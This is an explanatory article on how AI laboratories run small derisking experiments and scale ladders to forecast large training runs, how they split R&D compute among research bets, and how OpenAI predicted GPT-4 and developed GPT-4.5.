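# Small-scale tests of new AI training methods and what they reveal before release

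## What a derisking experiment is and what it measures

A derisking experiment is a training run that an AI laboratory does to find out whether a new method works before using it in the final training run. The final run is larger and far more expensive, and it produces the model the laboratory releases. Laboratories derisk all kinds of changes, from a new filter on the training text to an entirely new way of training.

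AI developers run derisking experiments because a final training run costs too much to be the first test of an idea. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a total of about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Derisking runs cost much less than that, but they can still be expensive. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, recalled "a number of very large de-risking runs".

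"Derisking" also refers to the routine of testing each change before adopting it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its small open model SmolLM3, calls a change derisked when tests show that it improves the abilities the team wants, or that it brings another benefit, such as speed or stability, without hurting performance beyond an agreed limit. The team changed one thing at a time, added each successful change to the baseline, and tested the next idea against the updated baseline. It ran over 100 such tests, which together with debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

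A team can reduce the computation a test needs by training a model of the intended size on less text or by training a smaller model. For its tests, Hugging Face trained the full SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) instead of the final 11 trillion. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI planned its Kimi K2 model with a trillion parameters and ran some of its tests on a model with 3 billion.

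### What laboratories train

Training for most language models begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a lot of information from the text but has not been trained to solve problems on request.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practices a task and receives a reward for its good attempts. A reasoning model is a language model trained with RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. It can often do better by writing for longer, which uses more test-time compute, the computation done while the model answers rather than while it trains.

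A training paradigm here means a way of training that offers a new way to improve models. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* names two that the company scales: unsupervised learning (mainly pre-training) and chain-of-thought reasoning. Most derisking experiments test an improvement within a paradigm that already works, and laboratories have a well-developed method for measuring such improvements.

### The scale ladder

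Suppose a laboratory trains one small model the old way and one the new way, and the new one has the lower loss. The laboratory has learned that the method helps at that size. To learn about a run a thousand times larger it needs a trend, and for that it builds a scale ladder, a series of runs of increasing size. It trains the old method at each size, measures the loss on text that the models have not seen, and fits a curve:

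L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. E is the floor, the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The numbers a and b set how high above the floor the curve starts and how fast it falls. Plotting the loss minus E against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −b, which the laboratory extends to forecast a large run. With the invented values E = 1.8, a = 100 and b = 0.1, the loss is 2.80 at 10^20 FLOP, 2.59 at 10^21 and 2.12 at 10^25.

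Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built ladders of this kind in *ArchSpace*, an open platform for testing model designs, using five compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. A fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, so at each budget they trained several sizes and kept the lowest loss. They then froze the fitted formula and trained bigger models, using up to about ten times the largest budget on the ladder. The formula's predictions were off by less than 0.5%.

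They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, over ten times as much text per parameter as the ladder's runs at that size. For the design with the most runs, the formula now predicted too high a loss every time, by about 1% on average. This illustrates why extrapolation is safest when the large run differs from the small ones only in size.

Making small runs resemble the final one takes some care. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder of models from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, below a target with 23 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for any given token). The final run would repeat parts of its data several times. A small run would be too short to repeat any, so a data set that becomes less useful with repetition would look better than it is. Reflection AI therefore reduced the available data at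 each tier until every model repeated it about as often as the final one would. The company reports that the finished base model matched its predicted loss, and that models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters gave little signal.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a ladder of 16 small models to predict the test scores of two larger ones. The ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP in total. By the usual approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, that is about 1% of the compute the two larger models needed.

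### The compute multiplier

Once the old method has a fitted curve, a laboratory can express any improvement as a saving. It trains a model with the new method, notes the loss, and reads off the curve how much compute the old method would need to get there. That amount divided by the compute actually used is the compute multiplier:

m = (1/C) × ((L − E) / a)^(−1/b)

On the invented curve above, the old method reaches a loss of 2.80 at 10^20 FLOP. If the new method reaches 2.76 with the same compute, its multiplier is 1.5, because the old method would need 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP to reach that loss. Reflection AI calls this compute efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calls it the compute-equivalent gain, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. Some researchers measure the saving in training text instead. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for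 example, compares how many tokens two designs of the same size need to reach the same loss.

The multiplier turns small differences in loss into large differences in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute, because the exponent can be as low as 0.05. By the same arithmetic, the 0.5% accuracy that Wang and colleagues achieved corresponds to about 10% of compute. Reflection AI treats any change in its measure below 5% as noise from random seeds and sampling.

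A method's multiplier also varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

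That is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's rule of thumb that a change that hurts a small model can be confidently ruled out for a large one. The rule comes from adjustments to a standard transformer at 1 to 3 billion parameters, and it is probably sound in that setting. But a laboratory that had applied it to the transformer itself, at a small enough size, might have rejected the architecture.

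### A hypothetical method that fades

The opposite mistake is to scale up a method whose advantage is shrinking. Suppose a hypothetical method has a multiplier of 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.35 at 10^21, a 10% drop. If the multiplier keeps falling 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, it will be 1.5 × 0.9^k after k increases. It reaches 1, where the method has no advantage, at k ≈ 3.85, or near 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The table uses the invented curve from before.

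| Compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.50 | 2.800 | 2.760 |
| 10^21 | 1.35 | 2.594 | 2.571 |
| 10^22 | 1.22 | 2.431 | 2.419 |
| 10^23 | 1.09 | 2.301 | 2.297 |
| 10^24 | 0.98 | 2.198 | 2.199 |
| 10^25 | 0.89 | 2.116 | 2.120 |

At 10^25 FLOP the new method is worse than the old one, which would reach the same loss with 11% less compute.

The laboratory could have predicted this from the two small runs only if it had measured them very accurately. If the first multiplier came out 10% too low, both readings would be 1.35, and the forecast would be 1.35 at any size. On this curve, an error of 0.01 in the measured loss is enough to cause that. If the readings were 1.5 and 1.35 but each true value could be 10% higher or lower, the multiplier at 10^25 could be anything from 0.36 to 2.2.

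The remedy is to use more tiers and larger ones. Reflection AI accepts a change only if it helps reliably across tiers without harming stability or test scores. It periodically combines the accepted changes and trains the next tier up with them, which also catches changes that work alone but interfere with one another.

### Retuning between sizes

Something much like the hypothetical case has happened with optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, and researchers disagree about what it means. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with the standard one, AdamW. At 0.1 billion parameters, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much training text as the best of them, but at 1.2 billion it needed only about 1.1 times as much. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one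 of the leading new optimizers, would perform slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

Every optimizer has settings that the experimenter must choose. The most important is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. If it is too small, the model learns slowly, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable. The best value depends on the method and the size of the model, so a comparison can be misleading if it uses a learning rate chosen for a different method or a different model size.

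A small-scale test can overstate a new method's benefit if researchers tune the new method and neglect the old one. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changed only AdamW's learning rate, and got up to a twofold speedup. They conclude that many published claims of a twofold gain over AdamW reflect a weak baseline. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports a similar problem with comparisons of training data, where slight changes in the learning rate can give inconsistent findings about which data set is better.

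The other approach is to tune both methods on a small model and use the same settings on larger ones. The large runs are then badly tuned, perhaps one more badly than the other, and the multiplier changes for reasons unrelated to the method. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the reported decline. They used hyperparameter transfer, which adjusts the settings by rule as the model grows. Their main rule, μP (maximal update parameterization), scales each layer's learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For AdamW, doubling the width of a hidden layer halves its learning rate. Muon follows a different rule, under which a square layer's learning rate stays the same as the width grows.

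Muon and two related optimizers kept an advantage of a factor of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when Qiu and colleagues used the right rules to scale learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing). The advantage vanished quickly when these settings were not scaled. When they scaled Muon by the rule that suits AdamW, its advantage fell below 1.1 at the largest size.

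This does not fully settle the matter, because Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer at sizes up to 0.5 billion parameters and fitted a formula to set the values at 1.2 billion. But they checked that formula with a full search at the larger size only for AdamW. They also trained on up to eight times as much text per parameter as the usual optimum, and used larger batches. Qiu and colleagues say the different set-ups make the studies hard to reconcile. Either way, poor tuning at any one size can distort a multiplier measured across several sizes.

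Good tuning takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues' search for a good recipe for one 1-billion-parameter model used about ten times as much as a single run with the recipe they chose. They offer contributors three grades of comparison: reusing all the old method's settings, searching again for the best model size, or searching again for learning rate and batch size too. The first grade takes the least compute but favours the old method, because the settings were chosen for it. Comparisons are also more reliable when the runs finish, since both Wang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues saw rankings reverse late in training, as the learning rate came down.

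### Known recipes and exploratory methods

All of this works for an improvement to a known recipe, because the laboratory has an old method, a fitted trend for it and a number to compare. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs had the same basis.

An exploratory method has no such trend. The first people to try RL on long chains of thought had no series of earlier runs to extend, and no reason to expect the pre-training formula to apply. (Researchers have since fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs, in which the score climbs and then levels off.) An exploratory experiment may instead produce a rising score or a behaviour nobody had seen before. Such a result can convince the people who see it without giving a multiplier or a slope. A failure is even harder to interpret, because the method may be bad or the model may be too small for it.

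Loss is also the wrong measure for some of these methods. Even in ordinary pre-training, it is only a proxy for ability. Hugging Face notes that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the text is easier to predict, but the resulting model isn't necessarily more capable. A method meant to teach mathematics has to be judged by how many problems the model solves, and a small model may solve almost none at first.

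### Four dates

Knowing early that a method works is different from being able to forecast the gain accurately. Four dates mark a method's progress from the first experiment to public release.

- The first internal sign is the earliest dated result that made people inside the laboratory think the method worked.
- The decision to scale is the point at which the laboratory committed substantially more compute or staff to it.
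- The public announcement is the first time the laboratory described the method or showed its results to outsiders.
- The public release is the first day on which outsiders could use a model trained with it.

Lead time is the number of months from the first internal sign to the first public release. If a laboratory saw a first sign in January, decided to scale in April, announced in September and released in December, the lead time is eleven months, and the public had notice for the last three.

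Announcement and release usually leave a public record. The first two dates mostly come from interviews and recollections after the method has succeeded, when people know which of many promising plots to remember. Methods that showed early promise and then came to nothing seldom get a date. Wang and colleagues complain that large laboratories rarely document in their public reports which ideas they abandoned, or why.

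## How labs divide compute among research bets

AI companies spend most of their research and development (R&D) compute on work other than the final training runs for the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

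| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments of all sizes, basic research, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and models the companies never released. Derisking experiments are only part of that, and the companies do not say how much.

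Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the Core Memory podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that more compute goes into exploration than into training "the actual artifact".

### Where the shares come from

The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents they published for their initial public offerings in January 2026. OpenAI has published nothing similar, so its total comes from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024. Those documents included projections for the rest of that year.

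Those reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. The share for final runs doesn't depend much on this assumption. It would be 12% of a $4 billion total if OpenAI had not spread the cost, and 8% of a $6 billion total if it had spread the cost over three years.

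To estimate what the final runs cost, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's training some months before release. For most models they started from an estimate of the FLOP used in training and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed, measured in operations per second, that it reaches in practice. The article assumes a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. On Nvidia H800 chips, which it takes as standard, a run of 10^24 FLOP would then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Utilisation is lower in RL, where much of the work is generating attempts, but the article gives a range of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

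The finding that final runs are a minority of the spending is fairly robust. Even if GPT-4.5 had cost $1.2 billion, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would have accounted for 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The differences between the companies are much less certain. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu could only narrow the cost of training it to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although that figure still includes the experiments behind Hailuo in the R&D total.

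The totals may also be too low. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending lists $142 million of R&D compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu count for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total should be higher and the share for final runs lower. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it rented, so its true share for final runs is probably lower too.

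These figures are shares of spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of computation, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers debug failed jobs. If OpenAI's final runs reached 35% utilisation and everything else reached 15%, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 20% of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration. In theory they should, since they can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of the leaders' models, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Hugging Face followed a mostly known recipe for SmolLM3, and the main training run took 63% of the GPU-hours. But that figure covers only one project,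 while the company figures include research that never led to a model.

### Newer disclosures

Denain and Wu hoped that IPOs by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring better data. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which US regulators require before a company lists its shares. OpenAI has postponed its listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

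Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models. For the first half of 2025, the same calculation gives $1.20 billion out of $2.33 billion, or about 52%. These figures combine final training runs with experiments, so they can't be used to calculate an equivalent of OpenAI's 9.6%.

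AI companies divide compute between R&D and inference, or running finished models, mostly for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025. R&D had taken a larger share the year before.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
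| OpenAI, 2025 | not given | not given | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI took the Anthropic figures in this table from press reports that predate the filing, and calls them somewhat speculative.

Anthropic's third-quarter results show again why spending is an imperfect measure of research. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.86 billion that quarter, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, so its spending rose faster than the amount of computation. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and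 O'Reilly (2026) object that the company does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing power. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more disclosure.

### How OpenAI chooses

Chen told Core Memory in December 2025 that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. He said the ranking and the resulting compute allocations show the research staff of about 500 what the priorities are.

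Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If half of the 2025 budget, about $8 billion, went to R&D across 300 projects, each project received roughly $28 million on average. Few projects can have been close to that average, because they probably ranged from small experiments to the largest models.

By June 2026, OpenAI was concentrating its compute more. In another interview, Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen described three main areas of research: pre-training, RL, and alignment and post-training (the further training that shapes a model's behaviour). Each organisation within research has about three to five bets tied to the company's main plan. If there is one organisation for each area, that would make nine to fifteen main bets.

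Chen said he gives "big swaths of compute" to these bets and adds flexible pools that managers can use for whatever they believe in. Managers can also use the pools to adjust his allocations. As a result, a method can get its first tests without being in the company's main plan, and a manager can keep a project going for a while after it has ranked poorly.

According to Chen, the overall plan stays fairly stable, but the order of the work and the resources for each part change. When leaders allocate compute, they have to reconsider whether chips and people are assigned to the most important work. Managers set some of the direction, and their enthusiasm for an idea has influence because they are often researchers with strong records. The early bet on reasoning models depended on the conviction of a few senior people. But Chen said that individual researchers have also changed the plan by bringing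 "cold hard evidence" for ideas nobody was steering towards, and that many of these ideas became core parts of it.

The value of that evidence depends on the quality of the tests. Chen warned that researchers can train a model on problems very similar to those in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and get a high score that is a poor measure of its wider ability. He favours having one team create the tests and another improve the models, so that the people who write the questions have no incentive to make them easy.

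Projects can also lose their compute without failing. Chen said one of the hardest decisions is telling people that "this is a project that we just can't fund right now". Researchers compete for chips, and he said they are very creative in trying to make backroom deals for them. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said he sometimes had to ask researchers to hand over a project they cared about, or to share credit for a breakthrough they could have reached alone, because two or three talented people would get there faster.

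This process affects how to read the four dates in a method's history. If Chen and Pachocki review every project every one to two months, a strong result should reach them within about two months of the first internal sign, if someone recognises it as strong. A promising method may then wait through several reviews before it is scaled because another bet ranks higher. A long lead time can therefore reflect a shortage of compute as well as technical difficulty, and a project that disappears from the list was not necessarily a bad idea. Chen said that failed bets still produce valuable write-ups, so OpenAI may have a much better record of abandoned ideas than the public does.

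### Selection at other laboratories

Anthropic has revealed much less. It runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, and says that customers want more compute than it has. Research must therefore compete with paying customers for the same chips. The filing does not explain how Anthropic divides compute between training, research and serving customers, who makes that decision, or what results a research project must show to get chips.

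Outsiders do not know even the total compute available to Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratory, because their parent companies also use enormous numbers of chips for other purposes. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

Two smaller developers, Reflection AI and Hugging Face, have published the rules they use to judge experiments. Both decide whether to keep a change mainly by testing whether it beats an existing recipe.

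OpenAI faces a harder choice because it ranks improvements to known methods alongside attempts to find new ones. A 10% compute saving in pre-training and an odd but exciting result in RL can't be measured on the same scale, so someone has to judge which deserves more compute. That is probably why Chen talks so much about conviction and persuading colleagues. His emphasis doesn't show that OpenAI is less rigorous about ordinary improvements, because his interviews concern the whole portfolio, while the two smaller companies were documenting how they built particular models.

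### Whether experiments can stay small

Researchers disagree about whether useful experiments must grow as the largest models grow. The answer determines what a laboratory gains from more compute. Let R be the compute available for experiments and F the compute in the largest training run. If the size of a useful experiment grows as F^g, then the number of experiments the laboratory can afford is proportional to

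R / F^g

As the final run grows, experiments can stay the same size if g = 0 but have to grow in proportion to it if g = 1. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If R and F both grew by that factor, OpenAI could run 17 times as many experiments with g = 0, about four times as many with g = 0.5, and no more than before with g = 1.

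How far labour can substitute for compute depends on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, a lab with plenty of chips will soon run short of good ideas and people to test them, so extra researchers will speed up its progress. They will mostly wait for chips if experiments have to grow along with the final training run.

The argument for larger experiments is that a method's advantage can change with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. If a lab's largest experiment stays the same size while its final run grows, the lab has to extrapolate further each time, and small measurement errors matter more. OpenAI's staff recalled very large derisking runs for GPT-4.5, which suggests that the company did not trust small runs to reveal every problem.

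Those who think experiments can stay small can cite accurate forecasts from small models. Wang and colleagues, for example, predicted the results of runs up to ten times larger than their small test runs. If Qiu and colleagues are right that poor tuning explains much of why gains from new methods shrink in larger models, the remedy is better tuning rather than bigger experiments.

If a laboratory always needs a ladder with about 1% of the final run's compute, as in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, its experiments grow in proportion to the final run even though they are small, so g = 1. To show that g is close to 0, researchers would have to keep the ladder the same size and forecast larger and larger targets without losing accuracy. A tenfold extrapolation is a start, but laboratories often need to extrapolate much further.

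The size of the experiments can't be determined from spending data. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 beyond its final training runs. If all of that had gone to experiments, it could have paid for 900 at $5 million each or 90 at $50 million each, and the final runs' share of R&D compute spending would have been 9.6% in both cases.

A longer history of compute, staff and research progress would contain more information, but it has a similar weakness. To choose how to measure compute, an economist already needs to know how large a useful experiment has to be. OpenAI had about 20 people when Chen joined in 2018 and about 500 in research alone by the end of 2025, and its models and stock of chips also grew enormously. Compute became abundant when measured in FLOP, but the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support grew much more slowly. An economist who uses the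 second measure may attribute more of the same progress to researchers.

The constraint may also differ between kinds of research. McGrew said that pre-training a model fills a data centre for months, and that a substantially larger run has to wait for a new data centre, which takes years. He gave an example from reasoning models where labour was the constraint. While training o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI knew it wanted the model to use tools such as a web browser during its chain of thought, but this was difficult to implement and took another six months.

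A training run on the scale of GPT-4, which took one of the world's largest computing budgets in 2022, can now be a small experiment. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could do dozens of such runs at once, and it estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

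## GPT-4 and GPT-4.5: predicting a large pre-training run

GPT-4 is the best-known case of a laboratory forecasting a large pre-training run from much smaller ones. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, with evidence that the company had predicted the final loss and some of the coding scores. Conditions were good for forecasting because GPT-4 was a pre-trained transformer like OpenAI's earlier models, and OpenAI trained the small models in the same way as the large one. GPT-4.5, which scaled pre-training further, took about two years to develop and had a much more mixed reception than GPT-4.

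### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

OpenAI explained in its launch post that extensive tuning of the model itself is not feasible for a training run as large as GPT-4's. It therefore built training software and optimization methods that behaved predictably at different sizes. About a year before the launch, it trained GPT-3.5 as a first "test run" of the new system and found and fixed some bugs.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the same kind of curve as in the first section, using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run started and used no partial results from it. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

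OpenAI measured this loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. In an April 2025 conversation quoted in *GPT 4.5*, its staff explained that training data covering most of the internet may include the test text, so a change that only helps the model memorize will look like an improvement. They said the internal code was still their best test text.

OpenAI's 10,000-fold extrapolation goes far beyond the tenfold one that Wang and colleagues checked. It supports the view that experiments can stay small as the final run grows, at least for predicting the loss of a known recipe. But OpenAI showed the match between predicted and actual loss in a graph, where an error in loss too small to see could still mean a sizeable error in compute. OpenAI also needed GPT-3.5, itself a full-sized product, to find bugs in the system.

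The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the fraction of its attempts that pass. OpenAI found that the following relation held approximately:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average is over the chosen problems. Suppose a model passes one problem 1% of the time, and k is 0.15 (an invented value). Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies −log(pass rate) by about 0.71, so the pass rate rises to 3.8%, then 10%, then 20%. The small model would appear unable to solve the problem in only a few attempts, but with thousands of attempts researchers can measure the 1% and see the trend.

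OpenAI fitted this relation to models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before training ended. OpenAI could include only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for four others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

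These were real predictions, though only OpenAI could check when it made them. They covered an ability the small models already had to some degree. The method could not have predicted results on the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would have been most surprising.

### The task whose trend reversed

OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The task, called hindsight neglect, was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and must say whether it was worth taking. Suppose a man had a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 50% chance of losing $10, and he lost. The bet was still worth taking, because its expected value was a gain of $45.

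Before the question, the model is shown several solved examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose. The answers given are correct, but they fit two rules, judging a bet by its expected value or judging it by its outcome. A model that learns the second rule will get the man's bet wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models generally start near random performance on this task and fall below it at around 10^22 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4 reversed this trend, although extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted an even worse result. One plausible explanation is that models learn to spot the misleading pattern before they learn to ignore it, so a curve fitted to the first stage would not predict the second.

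OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged this limit when discussing the next model with the Financial Times in late 2023. In remarks that Thompson collected, he said that until OpenAI trained the model, predicting its new abilities was "a fun guessing game".

### Arrakis and Orion in the press

Much of what outsiders know about the period after GPT-4 comes from reporters' anonymous sources. The first setback to become public was a model called Arrakis. Victor and Holmes reported in The Information (*OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*) that OpenAI's engineers began working on it in late 2022. The company wanted a model that could run ChatGPT more cheaply than GPT-4. It also hoped to show Microsoft, with which it was negotiating a $10 billion deal, how fast it could produce new models. By mid-2023 it had scrapped the launch.

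The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* gives more details from The Information's account. Arrakis was partly a sparse model, which saves computation by activating only parts of the network at a time. Training began in spring 2023, but the model did not perform well enough, and OpenAI gave up after about a month of adjustments. The news became public on 17 October 2023, according to the date in a Fortune article by Meyer (2023), several months after OpenAI made its decision.

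Later coverage of Orion, the project that OpenAI intended to become GPT-5, gave a different account of Arrakis. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a technology site that seems to draw on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes Arrakis as a mid-2023 training run that also tested a new design for Orion. The run was slow, which suggested that a larger one would take an extremely long time and cost too much.

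In the first account, Arrakis was a cheaper product that turned out not to be good enough, while in the second it was a derisking experiment that gave a useful warning. Both could be true if OpenAI was trying out a design it hoped to use twice, but neither account has a named source to settle the matter. Either way, before committing the much larger amount of compute that Orion would need, OpenAI learned from a training run that a design was not ready.

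The Journal's main report on the project's troubles was Seetharaman (2024), *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, published on 20 December 2024. According to the article's opening, which OODA Loop reproduces, Orion had been in development for more than 18 months, and Microsoft had expected to see it around the middle of 2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months. New problems arose each time, and the model fell short of what researchers had hoped. The article also said there might not be enough data in the world to make the model smart enough.

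TechSpot adds that the first run was slower than expected, with the same implication for a full-scale run as in the Arrakis story. Both accounts probably describe the same run. If so, one of the "at least two" runs may have been mainly a design test, and the Journal's count does not mean that OpenAI twice trained a finished GPT-5 and threw it away.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) called the model its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". Mark Chen told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". He attributed the long gap since GPT-4 partly to the company's work on reasoning.

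The name GPT-4.5 indicates how large a step OpenAI intended. In the April 2025 conversation, its staff said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute, and that they were aiming for another tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. That is half a step on this scale, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. Readers of the Journal's story were expecting GPT-5.

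The same conversation gives the best on-the-record history of the project. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automatically produced notes, quotes a team member as saying that the project began "basically two years ago or so", when the team knew that a large new cluster of chips was coming. That puts the start around spring 2023. According to another quotation, work began about a year before the training run, which would put the start of the run around spring 2024. These dates are approximate, but they fit both the Journal's figure of more than 18 months and the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

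The team did the very large derisking runs during that year of preparation. According to Deciphr AI's summary, it added its changes in a careful order and did scaling studies to check that each one still helped in larger models.

Despite this preparation, OpenAI learned some things about its methods only from the full-sized run. A team member said one of the more surprising things was how different parts of their work scaled, and that the finished model had nuanced abilities nobody had predicted. Some changes the team made mid-run also helped more than expected.

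Many of the other surprises came from hardware and software. No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to train the model across several at once, which required changes to the system it had used for GPT-4. Failures were frequent early in the run because the hardware was new. The team started the run with unsolved problems, as it said it almost always does. At one point the estimated training time on its tracker was two years, but this fell as engineers fixed problems.

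One bug shows why small runs can miss problems. It caused a crash only once in every hundred or thousand training steps, so a short derisking run might have crashed once or not at all. Engineers were investigating several problems with seemingly unrelated symptoms, and when they voted on the likely cause, the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the widely used software on which OpenAI had built its system. OpenAI's code reached a part of that function that most users never use.

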